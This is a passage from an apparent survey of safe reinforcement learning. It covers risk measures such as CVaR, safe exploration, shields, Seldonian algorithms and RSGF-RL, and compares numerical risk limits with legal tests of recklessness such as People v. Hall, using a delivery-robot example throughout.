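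Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) refuted the theorem in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, using an example that can be checked by hand. Outcomes in the example are rewards, so higher is better and the tail is the lowest half of outcomes (α is 50%). An episode starts in state A or state B with equal probability. State B always gives a reward of 10. In state A, the agent can take 0 for certain or accept a gamble that loses 50 with probability 40% and wins 100 with probability 60%.

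If the agent takes the certain 0, the worst half of outcomes are all 0, so the CVaR is 0. If it gambles, the worst half consists of the 20% of episodes that lose 50 and another 30% that pay 10, which average −14. The best possible CVaR is therefore 0, but the decomposition gives 4.

The error comes from the order of the choices. In reality, the agent first commits to an action in A, and the tail depends on that choice. The decomposition in effect fixes the weight on A first and lets the agent respond to it. When the weight is above 0.6, the tail includes enough of the gamble's wins to make gambling look better, and below 0.6 the certain 0 looks better. The least favourable weight is 0.6, where both actions seem to be worth 4, so the calculation gives no reason to prefer the certain 0 over a gamble with a true value of −14.

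A finer grid of risk levels doesn't help. The identity still holds for evaluating a policy that doesn't depend on the risk level, and methods based on the running total are unaffected. Hau and colleagues also proved that a similar decomposition works for VaR. In that case, the weights and the agent's actions are both chosen to maximise the result, so the order of the choices doesn't matter.

Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, explained when the calculation goes wrong. A policy that depends on the risk level can prescribe an action at one level when the action's true place in the tail corresponds to a different level. Whenever no consistent assignment of levels exists, the calculation overestimates the policy's performance. A policy may therefore appear to satisfy a safety limit when it doesn't.

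They also proved that a single policy can't always be optimal for every α. In a version of the example with three actions, starting with α at 25%, 50% or 75% leads to the same state at the same risk level of 50%, but each starting value requires a different action there. They advise training a separate policy for each α.

### The choice of α, and harm on every trip

The delivery robot's verdict against route R depends on how much of the distribution counts as the tail.

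| α | CVaR of route M | CVaR of route R |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 10 |
| 5% | 1 | 2 |
| 10% | 1 | 1 |
| 100% | 0.1 | 0.1 |

At α = 10%, a limit of 1 allows both routes, so the robot takes R again for its higher reward. At α = 100%, the tail is the whole distribution, so CVaR is the average. A small α puts more weight on rare, grave harms but leaves fewer episodes to learn from.

CVaR also ignores how often a harm occurs once that harm fills the tail. Suppose a fourth route had a reward of 9 and a harm of 1 on every trip. Its CVaR would be 1, the same as M's at 5%, so under a limit of 1 the robot would take that route and scratch a car door every time. Adding a limit of 0.1 on average harm would rule out the fourth route and leave M as the best choice.

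## Keeping within the limit while still learning

A policy can meet a limit at the end of training even if earlier versions broke it thousands of times. In the Safety Gym tests, PPO with a multiplier finished with almost no harm above the limit, but over the whole of training it still caused about a quarter as much harm per step as PPO with no limit. This hardly matters in simulation, but a robot that learns on a real pavement has to meet the limit with every policy it tries, including the first, when it has the least data.

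A safe learner can't rely on the usual way of finding out whether an action is dangerous, which is to try it. It needs another source of knowledge, such as a rough map, a model of the world or records of how an older policy behaved.

### Two probabilities

Claims about safe learning often contain two probabilities that are easy to confuse. Suppose a company says, with 95% confidence, that its delivery robot harms someone on at most 1% of trips. The 1% is the tolerance, a limit on how often trips cause harm. The 95% confidence level means that if the company collected fresh data and repeated its analysis many times, it would make a false claim at most 5% of the time.

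When the claim is false, the confidence level does not limit the true rate of harm. In the worst case, the robot then harms someone on every trip. The overall chance of harm on a trip, allowing for misleading data, could therefore be as high as 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 100%, or about 6%. Lowering the tolerance from 1% to one in a million would only reduce this to about 5%.

Papers use δ for either probability, and sometimes for something else. Here δ is still the tolerance and ζ is the permitted probability of a false claim, so the confidence level is 1 − ζ.

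### The price of evidence

Suppose the robot completes $n$ independent trips without harming anyone. If the true probability of harm is $p$, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A hundred trips without harm show only that the rate of harm is below about 3%. On Route R, where the true rate is 1%, the robot would complete a hundred trips without harm 37% of the time. To certify a rate of one in 10,000, it needs about 30,000 trips without harm, which takes about four years at 20 trips a day.

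Raising confidence from 95% to 99% increases the requirement from 30,000 trips to about 46,000, whereas showing a tenfold lower rate of harm takes ten times as many trips. A robot can fail the test even if its true rate is one accident in 100,000 trips, ten times better than required, because it still has a 26% chance of at least one accident in 30,000 trips. After one accident, it would need about 47,000 trips in total to pass.

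All this assumes that the policy stays the same. A learning agent changes its policy after every batch of episodes, and strictly speaking the count then starts again. Evidence about the old policy applies to the new one only if there is a reason to think they behave alike.

### Staying within reach of home

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, define safety as the ability to return. Many exploration algorithms steer the agent towards states it has rarely visited, and their guarantees assume that it can always get from any state to any other. This assumption fails for a helicopter, which can't fly again after it has crashed. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore require that, if someone recalled the agent at a random time $T$, it could get back to its starting point with at least a chosen probability $q$.

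The agent doesn't know exactly what the world is like, so it works with a belief, a probability distribution over possible versions of the world. The requirement is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{belief}}\big[\Pr(\text{the agent gets home from } s_T)\big] \ge q.$$

A single return policy has to work in every version of the environment. Suppose a rover knows that one of two paths leads out of a valley and the other is a trap, but not which is which. Each version has a way home, but no single policy works in both, so entering the valley would be unsafe.

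The number $q$ reflects both chance and the agent's ignorance. In one of Moldovan and Abbeel's small examples, a move is safe with probability 80% because an unseen square would block the way back at one of its five possible heights. The square's height is already fixed, so the 20% chance of being blocked reflects only what the agent doesn't know.

It is NP-hard to decide whether any safe policy exists. The algorithm therefore enforces a stricter condition that is easier to compute, and repeats four steps:

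1. Update the belief with the latest observations.
2. Find the best way home from every state on the average map, with a penalty for each uncertain move. This gives a lower bound on the probability of return.
3. Find the policy that explores most while keeping the average of these bounds at $q$ or above. This is a CMDP, so a linear programme can solve it.
4. Take one action. If the policy would choose at random, take the safest of its options.

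The penalty for uncertainty was essential. When the method used only the average map, with $q$ at 98%, it did as badly as exploration with no safety constraint.

Moldovan and Abbeel tested the algorithm on a simulated rover, using elevation data from a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of no more than 5 degrees. They measured how much uncertainty about the terrain the rover had removed after 15,000 steps.

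| Required probability of return | Reduction in uncertainty (entropy) |
|---|---|
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |
| None | 3,214 |

The rover with no constraint learned the least because it soon got stuck in a crater, so safety and exploration don't always conflict. Among the constrained rovers, though, the ones that took more risk learned more.

The guarantee depends on the designer's starting assumptions. If they make the true terrain seem very unlikely, the computed probability of return will be wrong. The guarantee also protects only the rover, not the people around it. The delivery robot can drive home after breaking someone's leg on route R, so R is perfectly safe by this definition. Moldovan and Abbeel mention that their method can instead limit the probability of leaving a predefined safe set. This would cover harm to others if the designer can say in advance which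 states belong in the set.

### Growing a safe set

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduces SafeOpt, an algorithm that starts from a setting known to be safe and works outwards. Wachi and colleagues class it as an attempt to satisfy a safety constraint at every step, even during learning.

Suppose the delivery robot has to choose a speed, and $f(x)$ is its clearance from pedestrians at speed $x$, which must be at least $f_{\min}$. SafeOpt models $f$ with a Gaussian process, a statistical model in which similar settings tend to have similar results. For each speed the model gives a prediction with a range of uncertainty, which is narrow near speeds the robot has tried. Let $\ell_t(x)$ be the bottom of that range after $t$ trials, and let $L$ be the fastest rate at which $f$ can change. The safe set is then

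$$S_t = \{x' : \ell_t(x) - L\,|x - x'| \ge f_{\min} \text{ for some } x \in S_{t-1}\}.$$

For example, the required clearance might be 0.5 metres. In trials at 1 metre per second, the clearance is at least 0.9 metres, and each extra metre per second can reduce it by at most 0.4 metres. Every speed up to 2 metres per second is therefore safe to try. If the clearance in trials at 2 metres per second is then at least 0.7 metres, the highest speed that is safe to try rises to 2.5 metres per second.

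From the safe settings that might be the best or might enlarge the safe set, SafeOpt tries the one with the widest range of uncertainty. With probability at least 1 − ζ, no setting it ever tries falls below the threshold. The tolerance for violations is zero, so the only probability in the guarantee is the confidence level.

That guarantee requires a safe starting point, a function as smooth as the model assumes and a correct value of $L$. If clearance drops sharply at some speed because the brakes overheat, the algorithm may confidently classify that speed as safe. It also can't cross a stretch of unsafe settings to reach better ones on the other side. Choosing between routes is harder because S, M and R have no natural order, so clean trips on S provide no evidence about M or R.

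*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) extends the idea to sequences of decisions in which each action has a predictable result. Like Moldovan and Abbeel, it requires that the agent be able to return, but its version of the requirement takes less computation. The paper tests the method on a rover exploring an unknown map.

### Shields

A shield is a separate program that checks the agent's actions against a model of the world. In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) explain that a shield can either give the agent a list of allowed actions or wait for the agent to choose and replace an unsafe choice with a safe one. A shield works the same way during and after training.

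Designers of the strictest shields treat the environment as an opponent. They start from the unsafe states and work backwards, marking as dangerous any state from which the environment could force the agent into an unsafe one. The shield then blocks every action that could lead to a marked state. If the model of the environment is right, the agent never violates the limit, even in its first episode. In a simulated delivery task, Könighofer and colleagues modelled a second drone as trying to collide with the first. The shielded agent never had a collision, and it learned the task in a fraction of the time an unshielded agent needed.

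In many real settings almost every action carries some tiny risk, and a shield like this would block nearly all of them. A probabilistic shield uses $v(s,a)$, the probability of harm after action $a$ in state $s$ if every later action is as safe as possible. It could block every action above a fixed threshold. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, compare each action with the safest one available, and allow it if

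$$\theta\, v(s,a) \le \min_{a'} v(s,a').$$

At $\theta = 1$ the shield allows only the safest actions, at 0.5 it allows up to twice the lowest risk, and at 0 it blocks nothing. It always allows the safest action, so the agent can act even when every option is dangerous. Shields with a fixed threshold need a separate rule for that case. The rule in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows actions that are close to the safest.

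Route S has no risk, so any $\theta$ above zero makes the delivery robot take it. If S is closed, R becomes the safest route, with a 1% risk, and M, with a 10% risk, is allowed only when $\theta$ is 0.1 or less. The rule ignores the size of the harm, just as a simple chance constraint does.

Jansen and colleagues tried their shield on the arcade game Pac-Man. They recorded how the ghosts moved in small mazes and built a model from the frequencies. Leaving out details that didn't affect safety, such as which dots Pac-Man had eaten, cut the model of one maze from roughly $10^{50}$ states to $10^{12}$. The shield looked ten steps ahead. Over 300 training games, it raised the share of wins from 4% to 84% in the smallest maze, which had one ghost, but only from 1% to 7% with three ghosts. Pac-Man never won against four ghosts, even with the shield, because looking ten steps ahead wasn't enough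 to avoid being surrounded.

Könighofer and colleagues found that allowing a small risk can help an agent learn. They simulated a drone delivering a package past buildings in gusty wind, with shields that allowed a 0%, 3% or 5% risk of a crash within 20 steps. Lower thresholds led to fewer crashes, but the agents allowed a 3% or 5% risk learned faster and collected more reward than both the agent allowed 0% and the agent with no shield.

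Such shields can let risk build up because they judge each action as if all later actions will be as safe as possible, and the agent need not act that way. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the safest course has a 10% risk and the agent meets two riskier options in turn. Either one alone would raise the risk to 19%, which is less than double, so a shield with $\theta = 0.5$ allows both. An agent that takes both faces a risk of 27%.

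Heck and colleagues proved that no design can avoid this problem entirely. Suppose a robot enters one of two rooms at random, each with one safe door and one door that is certain to cause harm, and the probability of harm must not exceed 50%. A policy that uses the harmful door in only one of the rooms meets the limit, but a policy that uses it in both doesn't. When the robot is in one room, the shield has no information about what it would have done in the other. The shield must therefore either block some policies that meet the limit or allow some that don't.

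A pessimistic shield assumes the worst about the paths the agent didn't take. It always keeps to the limit, but in tests it allowed no more than a zero-risk shield. An optimistic shield, which assumes the best about those paths, blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions. Heck and colleagues' compromise starts by allowing only the safest actions. After each episode, it adds choices the agent tried to make, but only if even the worst policy the shield would then allow stays within the limit. Every policy the agent runs in training is therefore safe according to the model. Adding choices during an episode would break this guarantee. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead adds the current safety level to the state, so that any memoryless policy in the enlarged problem stays within the overall limit.

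All these guarantees apply only to the model. Könighofer and colleagues point out that a shield can stop a drone from entering a state labelled "collision", but can't ensure that the camera has classified an object correctly. If the designer estimates the model from data, the guarantee again involves both kinds of probability. The shield in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies a risk threshold to each action, using the worst case in a set of models, and the actions it allows meet that threshold with high probability.

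### Algorithms that may return no solution

Thomas, Castro da Silva, Barto and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Preventing Undesirable Behavior of Intelligent Machines* that a learning algorithm should be free to decline. They called such algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. The user defines a function $g$ that is positive when a solution is unacceptable, and the algorithm $A$, given random data $D$, has to satisfy

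$$\Pr\big(g(A(D)) > 0\big) \le \zeta.$$

A typical Seldonian algorithm, like the HC-RLHF method for fine-tuning language models, chooses a candidate using one part of the data, tests it on the rest and returns "No Solution Found" if the candidate fails.

Thomas and colleagues used Seldonian algorithms to predict students' grades without favouring one sex, and to adjust insulin doses for simulated people with diabetes. In the diabetes task, the algorithm was supposed to change the dosing rule only if the data showed, with high confidence, that the change wouldn't make dangerously low blood sugar more common.

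In reinforcement learning, an algorithm can test a new policy on data from an older one, without running the new policy. It weights each recorded episode by the probability of its actions under the new policy divided by their probability under the old. Suppose the old policy takes route R on 1% of trips and the new one always takes it. Out of 30,000 recorded trips, only about 300 provide evidence about the new policy, and even if all 300 were harmless, the upper bound on its rate of harm would be about 1%. If the old policy never took route R, the records contain no evidence about the new policy, and the algorithm should return "No Solution Found".

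The guarantee assumes that future episodes come from the same distribution as the data. It doesn't ensure a useful result, since an algorithm that never returned a solution would satisfy it. Somebody also has to decide what the robot does until the algorithm returns a solution. Usually it keeps using the old policy, which may itself be dangerous.

Repeated testing weakens the guarantee. If a designer tests 20 unacceptable policies independently, each with a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Lu and Yi's certificate avoids this by covering every policy at once, but most methods have to divide the permitted error among the tests.

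### A bound for every round of training

In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Pol Mestres and colleagues at Caltech work out what an agent can guarantee during training using its own episodes and no model of the world. They call their method RSGF-RL, after robust safe gradient flow (RSGF).

Let $V$ be the expected safety cost minus its limit, so a policy is safe when $V \le 0$. In each round, the algorithm runs the current policy and estimates $V$, the gradient $g_c$ of $V$, and the direction $g_r$ in which reward improves. It then finds the step $\xi$ that solves

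$$\min_\xi\; \|\xi - g_r\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \tau \hat V + g_c \cdot \xi + \frac{\beta}{2}\|\xi\|^2 \le 0,$$

and changes the policy's parameters by $h\xi$, where $h$ is a step size. Leaving aside the term with $\beta$, the constraint says that the predicted new value of $V$ is at most $(1-\tau h)$ times the old one. If $\tau h$ is 0.1 and the policy is 5 below the limit, one round may use up at most 0.5 of that margin. If it is 5 above, the round has to remove at least 0.5 of the excess. The $\beta$ term is stricter on long steps, for which a straight-line prediction is less reliable.

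In practice, the algorithm makes an ordinary PPO update and checks it against the constraint. If the update fails the check, the algorithm replaces it with the nearest step that passes. If no step passes, it moves in the direction that lowers the safety cost.

With a constant step size, the safety cost after $t$ rounds satisfies

$$V_t \le (1-\tau h)^t\, V_0 + \big(1-(1-\tau h)^t\big)\,\bar c, \qquad \bar c = b + e + \frac{(b'+e)^2}{2\tau(\beta - Mh)}.$$

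Here $b$ and $b'$ are the biases in the estimates of $V$ and its gradient, $e$ is the sampling error, and $M$ measures how quickly the gradient can change. A policy that starts safe therefore never exceeds the limit by more than $\bar c$, and one that starts unsafe moves towards that margin. A designer who wants no violations can tighten the limit by $\bar c$.

The bound holds throughout $K$ rounds with probability at least $1 - K\zeta$, provided that a permitted step exists in every round, the step size is small enough and each round has enough episodes. The main requirement on their number is

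$$N \ge \frac{2dB^2 \ln(4d/\zeta)}{e^2},$$

where $d$ is the number of parameters in the policy and $B$ is the largest possible size of any component of a single episode's gradient estimate.

Mestres and colleagues trained three policies for a Unitree G1 humanoid robot and one for a small Crazyflie drone. The drone had to fly among obstacles, some of which headed straight for it, to reach a target that moved every five seconds.

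| Task | Safety requirement | Tolerance | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | Body at least 0.67 m high, limited tilt, weight over the feet | 10% | 520 million |
| Squatting | Body at least 0.4 m high | 10% | 590 million |
| Crawling | Body and head at most 0.2 m high | 10% | 790 million |
| Drone flight | At least 0.1 m from obstacles and the arena's edge | 5% | 790 million |

All the training took place in simulators, in ten-second episodes. The humanoid makes 50 decisions a second, so the 590 million training steps for squatting would have taken one real robot 137 days without a break.

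On all four tasks, RSGF-RL had far fewer violations than ordinary PPO, and it earned about as much reward as PPO in walking and drone flight. In the squatting task, it was safer than CPO and earned more reward, and it was safer than PPO with a multiplier while earning a very similar reward. PPO with a fixed penalty did about as well as RSGF-RL when the penalty was right, but the right penalty depended heavily on the task. The policies ran on the real robots without further training, and the drone avoided its obstacles and stayed inside the arena.

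Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't meet the conditions of their theorems. They used fewer episodes and larger steps than the theory allows, and the guarantees are loose compared with the safety they observed. The estimates had biases that nobody can yet bound tightly, partly because they came from learned critics. The yes-or-no chance constraint tended to stall learning, so the researchers limited a smoothed sum of per-step costs instead. For crawling, they also tightened the height limit from 0.3 to 0.2 metres during training, a change their analysis doesn't directly cover.

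The connections between the hidden layers of the squatting network alone account for 163,840 parameters. With $B = 1$, a sampling error of 0.01 and 95% confidence over the roughly 6,000 rounds of training, the formula requires about 80 billion episodes per round, but the actual training used 4,096 fragments of 24 steps. The settings also made $\tau h$ equal to 0.00001, so even if every assumption held, the bound would guarantee removing only about 6% of an initial violation by the end of training.

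The case for RSGF-RL, as for CPO, therefore rests on its experiments, which are encouraging. But its distinctive aim is safety during training, and so far it has achieved this only in simulators, where falls cause no injuries.

### When the environment changes

Suppose the delivery robot completes its 30,000 clean trips in summer. In winter, it encounters ice on 1% of its trips, and on each of those it falls into someone. Its rate of harm is then about 1%, a hundred times the certified rate. More summer trips wouldn't have revealed the problem. In general, if a change affects a given share of episodes, it can raise the probability of harm by up to that share, however good the earlier evidence was.

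Each method fails in its own way.

| Method | What has to stay the same | What can go wrong after a change |
|---|---|---|
| Returning home | Terrain the agent has already mapped | The way back that the agent relied on may be gone |
| SafeOpt | The safety of each setting | The algorithm may keep using a setting that is no longer safe |
| Shields | The transition probabilities in the model | The shield allows or blocks actions based on outdated risks |
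| Seldonian algorithms | The distribution that produced the data | The confidence level no longer applies to the returned policy |
| RSGF-RL | The environment used for training | The bound says nothing about violations in the new environment |

A confidence level doesn't account for these changes, because it is calculated on the assumption that the old conditions still hold. The designer can collect new data and start the count again, but only after somebody notices the change, and the robot has to do something in the meantime.

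Another option is to prepare for change in advance. Mestres and colleagues randomly varied friction, pushes and sensor errors while training the humanoid, and air drag and control delays while training the drone. This helped the policies cope with the move from simulator to hardware. But this method prepares a robot only for the kinds of variation the designer thought to include, and any failure rate measured this way depends on how often the designer made each kind occur.

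## Does a numerical limit capture what the law calls a substantial risk?

A designer who wants a robot to avoid substantial risks has to turn the word "substantial" into a number. Courts have never settled on one, though several have rejected 50%.

### The skier at Vail

On the last day of the 1997 season, a lift operator and former ski racer named Nathan Hall skied fast and straight down a bumpy slope on Vail mountain in Colorado, leaning back with his arms out for balance. He flew off a knoll, couldn't stop, and killed a skier below him. Prosecutors charged Hall with reckless manslaughter, which requires conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk of death. Two lower courts threw out the charge, and one reasoned that a risk of death is substantial only if death is more likely than not. Skiing too fast rarely kills anyone. A detective with eleven years in the county knew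 of only two other fatal collisions on the mountain.

In *People v. Hall* (2000), the Colorado Supreme Court sent the case to trial, holding that a risk can be substantial even when the chance of harm is well below 50%. The answer depends on both the likelihood and the magnitude of the harm. Someone who loads one chamber of a revolver, points it at another person's head and pulls the trigger takes a substantial risk of killing them, although the chance is no more than one in six. A fairly high chance of a very minor harm is probably not a substantial risk.

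The court also told judges not to describe the conduct too generally. Driving a truck seldom endangers anyone's life, but driving one with failing brakes on a highway does. The same problem affects a learning agent, because its probabilities depend on what its state description includes. Suppose a delivery robot's brakes are worn on 2% of trips, and it hurts someone on 40% of those trips and on no others. If the state doesn't record the condition of the brakes, every trip appears to carry a 0.8% risk, which is within a 1% tolerance. A court that knew the brakes were worn on a particular trip would consider the 40% risk.

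A jury eventually convicted Hall of criminally negligent homicide, and the Colorado Court of Appeals upheld the verdict in *People v. Hall* (2002). In Colorado, this crime also involves a substantial and unjustifiable risk, but one that the defendant failed to perceive. The jury therefore found the risk of death substantial without having to put a number on it.

### Possible, probable or substantial

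Australian jurisdictions use three different tests of recklessness, which the Victorian Law Reform Commission compared in an issues paper.

| Test | Example of where it applies | What makes a person reckless |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | Victoria, for offences against the person | Foreseeing that harm will probably result, and going ahead |
| Possibility | New South Wales, for most offences against the person other than murder | Foreseeing that harm might result, and unreasonably going ahead |
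| Substantial risk | Federal crimes | Being aware of a substantial risk that it is unjustifiable to take |

Even a result the law calls "probable" can have a chance of 50% or less. Courts in Victoria once required more than 50%, but they abandoned that requirement in a case about Russian roulette. The High Court of Australia has treated "probable" as a synonym for "likely", and has explained "likely" as a chance that is substantial, or "real and not remote", whether it is above or below 50%.

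On route R, the delivery robot has a 1% chance of breaking someone's leg. Harm on that route is possible but almost certainly not probable, and lawyers could argue about whether the risk is substantial. A company that moved its robots from Melbourne to Sydney might therefore need a stricter tolerance, even if Sydney's streets were no more dangerous.

Victoria's police and public prosecutors wanted to replace the probability test with one based on possibility. The Victorian Law Reform Commission (2024) recommended against this in its final report, although members of the High Court had criticised the existing test. The Commission found that a possibility test would be too broad on its own, and that adding a requirement of unreasonableness would make it more complex. It also noted that Victoria's offences and penalties had developed around the existing test, so lowering the threshold would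 mean reviewing the penalties too. The right threshold for recklessness therefore depends partly on the penalties attached to it, and a designer cannot determine those from a distribution of harm.

The federal test is the vaguest of the three, apparently on purpose. The Attorney-General's Department's guide to the *Commonwealth Criminal Code* suggests that the drafters chose "substantial risk" for its "irreducible indeterminacy". One difficulty is that recklessness is enough for murder and is also the default requirement for the most trivial federal offences. The guide mentions one textbook's view that the threshold varies with how socially acceptable the conduct is. If the conduct has no social value, any risk above a "bare logical possibility" counts as substantial.

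### A fixed threshold or a sliding one

The American text is ambiguous about what "substantial" means, and this affects the comparison with formal limits. *Should the Model Penal Code's Mens Rea Provisions Be Amended?* (Simons, 2003) distinguishes two readings. On one reading, "substantial" is a fixed threshold, perhaps 5%, whatever the harm and the reasons for risking it. A person would have to be aware of a 5% risk of death to be guilty of reckless manslaughter, and of a 5% chance that a customer was under age to be guilty of recklessly selling alcohol to a minor.

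On the other reading, the threshold falls as the conduct becomes harder to justify. Someone who fires a gun into the air to frighten a neighbour might be reckless even if the chance of killing anyone is tiny. The threshold could also fall as the harm becomes more serious, so that a 1% risk of death would be substantial but a risk of injury would have to reach 10%.

The drafters' commentary supports both readings. It refers to awareness of a substantial risk but never clearly requires awareness that the risk is unjustifiable, which suggests two independent requirements. But one footnote supports the sliding reading, stating that "less substantial risks might suffice" when there is no pretence of a justification. The decision in Hall's case also follows the sliding reading, at least for severity. Simons suggests that one solution would be to drop the word "substantial" and let the jury decide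 whether the person consciously took an unjustifiable risk.

If the threshold for a substantial risk is fixed, a chance constraint with a tolerance of 5% is a fairly good model of substantiality, provided each kind of harm has its own constraint. The constraint doesn't need to account for severity in that case, because a court would consider severity when deciding whether the risk was justified. If the threshold varies with severity, a single tolerance will be wrong for most harms. If it also varies with the actor's reasons, even a separate tolerance for each harm won't be enough, because a robot carrying urgent medicine would need a different tolerance from an empty robot on the same street.

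Even if "substantial" is read as a fixed threshold, a chance constraint matches the legal test only for risks below it. Nobody is reckless for taking such a risk, just as a chance constraint permits any policy within the tolerance. The law also allows a risk above the threshold if there are good enough reasons for it, while the chance constraint forbids it whatever the reasons. Stark (2019), in *The Reasonableness in Recklessness*, calls the requirement of substantial risk-taking plausible but controversial, and notes that it would leave some risks too small to need a justification.

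The two readings also differ over people who know there is some risk but wrongly think it is tiny, such as a speeding driver who is overconfident in their skill. A fixed threshold might make this driver negligent rather than reckless. American courts have disagreed about such cases. A New York defendant claimed he could stop a person's heartbeat and then stab them without harm. He killed a man by putting three knives and a hatchet into his chest. The state's highest court held that the jury should have been allowed to convict him of negligent homicide instead of reckless manslaughter. But a Texas court upheld a conviction for reckless manslaughter after the victim, with a knife, and the defendant, with a loaded gun, held a fatal contest to see who was quicker. According to Simons, that court seemed to think it irrelevant whether the defendant considered the risk minimal.

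An agent that checks a risk limit against its own predictions has the same weakness as the confident driver. If its model puts the chance of a collision at 0.1% when it is really 5%, the agent will appear to meet a 1% limit while exceeding it. Australian federal law addresses this problem by using the standpoint of a reasonable observer, who may know more than the defendant, to decide whether the risk was substantial. A pessimistic certificate like Lu and Yi's similarly replaces the agent's best guess with the worst estimate that the data reasonably allow.

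### How each limit treats severity

To compare the formal limits with the decision in Hall's case, suppose an episode can cause only one harm, of size $h$. Each limit then sets a highest permitted probability for that harm. A chance constraint with ceiling $d$ permits a probability of $\delta$ if $h$ is above $d$, and any probability otherwise. A limit of $b$ on average harm permits $b/h$. CVaR equals $ph/\alpha$ when the probability $p$ is below $\alpha$, and $h$ otherwise. A CVaR limit of $d$ therefore permits

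$$p \le \frac{\alpha d}{h} \quad \text{if } h > d,$$

and any probability if $h$ is at most $d$.

The table uses a ceiling of 1 with a tolerance of 5%, an average of at most 0.05, and a CVaR of at most 1 over the worst 5% of episodes. A scratched car door counts as 1 and a broken leg as 10. The other two sizes are invented.

| Harm | Size | Chance constraint | Average | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
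| Scuffed paint | 0.5 | 100% | 10% | 100% |
| Scratched door | 1 | 100% | 5% | 100% |
| Broken leg | 10 | 5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Death | 1,000 | 5% | 0.005% | 0.005% |

The chance constraint does not depend on how severe the harm is, which is hard to reconcile with the court's emphasis on magnitude. It permits both risks in Ashton's contrast, a 0.5% chance of breaking a window and a 0.5% chance of killing someone. The other two limits forbid the risk to life, but they allow the risk to the window if a broken window counts as 2.

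An average limit takes severity into account at every level of harm, but in strict proportion, so a harm ten times as large can be at most a tenth as likely. The courts have not adopted any such formula. Simons's illustrative figures of 1% for death and 10% for injury would match an average limit only if a death were ten times as bad as an injury. The average limit in the table also forbids a 20% chance of scuffed paint, although the Colorado court thought a high chance of a very minor harm was probably not a substantial risk.

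A CVaR limit comes closest to the court's description. It treats grave harms exactly as the average limit does and exempts minor ones. But the exemption is too broad, because it would allow a robot to scratch a door on every trip. In law, a person who is practically certain of causing damage acts knowingly, which is worse than acting recklessly.

Oddly, a CVaR limit can also make the permitted chance of serious harm depend on how often minor harm occurs. If the robot scratches a door on 10% of trips, those scratches fill the worst 5% of trips and bring the CVaR to its limit of 1. Any additional chance of a broken leg would then break the limit. In a trial for reckless manslaughter, by contrast, the risk of death doesn't become more substantial because the defendant also tends to cause minor property damage.

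### A schedule of tolerances

A schedule of tolerances avoids that problem by giving each kind of harm its own chance constraint:

$$\Pr_\pi(H_i) \le \delta_i \quad \text{for every kind of harm } i,$$

with smaller tolerances for worse harms. For example, $H_1$ might be damage to property, $H_2$ an injury and $H_3$ a death. This resembles the structure of criminal law, where manslaughter and criminal damage are separate offences, and scratched doors don't use up the allowance for deaths. A designer who prefers to limit total cost can set a tolerance for every level $x$ instead:

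$$\Pr_\pi(C > x) \le \delta(x) \quad \text{for all } x.$$

This is first-order stochastic dominance, which Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues described as the ideal for language models. Here the schedule $\delta(x)$ replaces their reference model.

Designers must still find a basis for a schedule, and the law provides only part of the ranking of harms that Ashton says they need. It treats death as worse than injury, but that doesn't help a designer compare a lost finger with a flooded house.

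The numbers are just as hard to justify. If a company tolerated Simons's 1% risk of death on each delivery, a robot making 20 deliveries a day could kill someone about every five days. Simons was illustrating when one person's act might count as reckless, not proposing a standard for a fleet of machines. Acceptable risk may also change as machines improve. Ashton discusses Abbott's argument that if human drivers and autonomous vehicles have to meet the same standard, better vehicles will eventually make it extremely demanding for humans. A tolerance based on today's drivers would then become too lenient.

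An agent that maximises reward will also accept any risk within the limit if doing so increases its reward. If the limit for death is 1% and a more dangerous route always gives more reward, the agent will choose a route with a 0.99% risk over one with a 0.1% risk, even for a trivial gain. And since all deaths fall into the same category, an accident that kills one person counts the same as one that kills ten. The designer could reduce both problems by adding a limit on the average number of deaths, but would have to choose that limit too.

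Work on the liability of AI developers has run into the same difficulty. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) considers when an AI agent's willingness to take risks would make its developers reckless, and concludes that no general conditions are available. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025) proposes judging a company partly by the validation certificate for its system, which records a measured error rate. In its example, a company deploys a self-driving car's perception model in snow, knowing that the certificate was based on sunny weather and that the model made many errors in simulated winter conditions. The example is a persuasive case of recklessness because the company knows the error rate is high, but it doesn't show how to judge a company whose error rate is worrying without being clearly high.

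### Harm that somebody else causes

Most formal limits treat a harmful state the same way regardless of who caused it. Ashton gives the example of a drone that should stay away from a volcano. For physical safety, it doesn't matter whether the drone flew there or the wind blew it there. But many laws prohibit a person only from causing a harm, such as a death. Ashton's classification of laws by what they restrict shows that a program would often have to represent much more than the present state.

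| What the law restricts | Example | What the program needs |
|---|---|---|
| A state | Driving above 30 miles per hour in a town | The present state |
| Causing a state | Trading that contributes to a disorderly market | A causal model |
| A sequence of actions | Careless driving | A memory of past actions |
| Actions that lead to a state | Causing death by careless driving | A memory and possibly a causal model |
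| Steps towards a future harm | Attempted murder | A forecast |
| Acting with a certain intent | Placing market orders in order to cancel them | A definition of intent |

Research on safe reinforcement learning has concentrated on limiting an agent's entry into dangerous states. Reckless manslaughter requires a person to cause a death with a particular state of mind, so such limits can cover only part of the offence.

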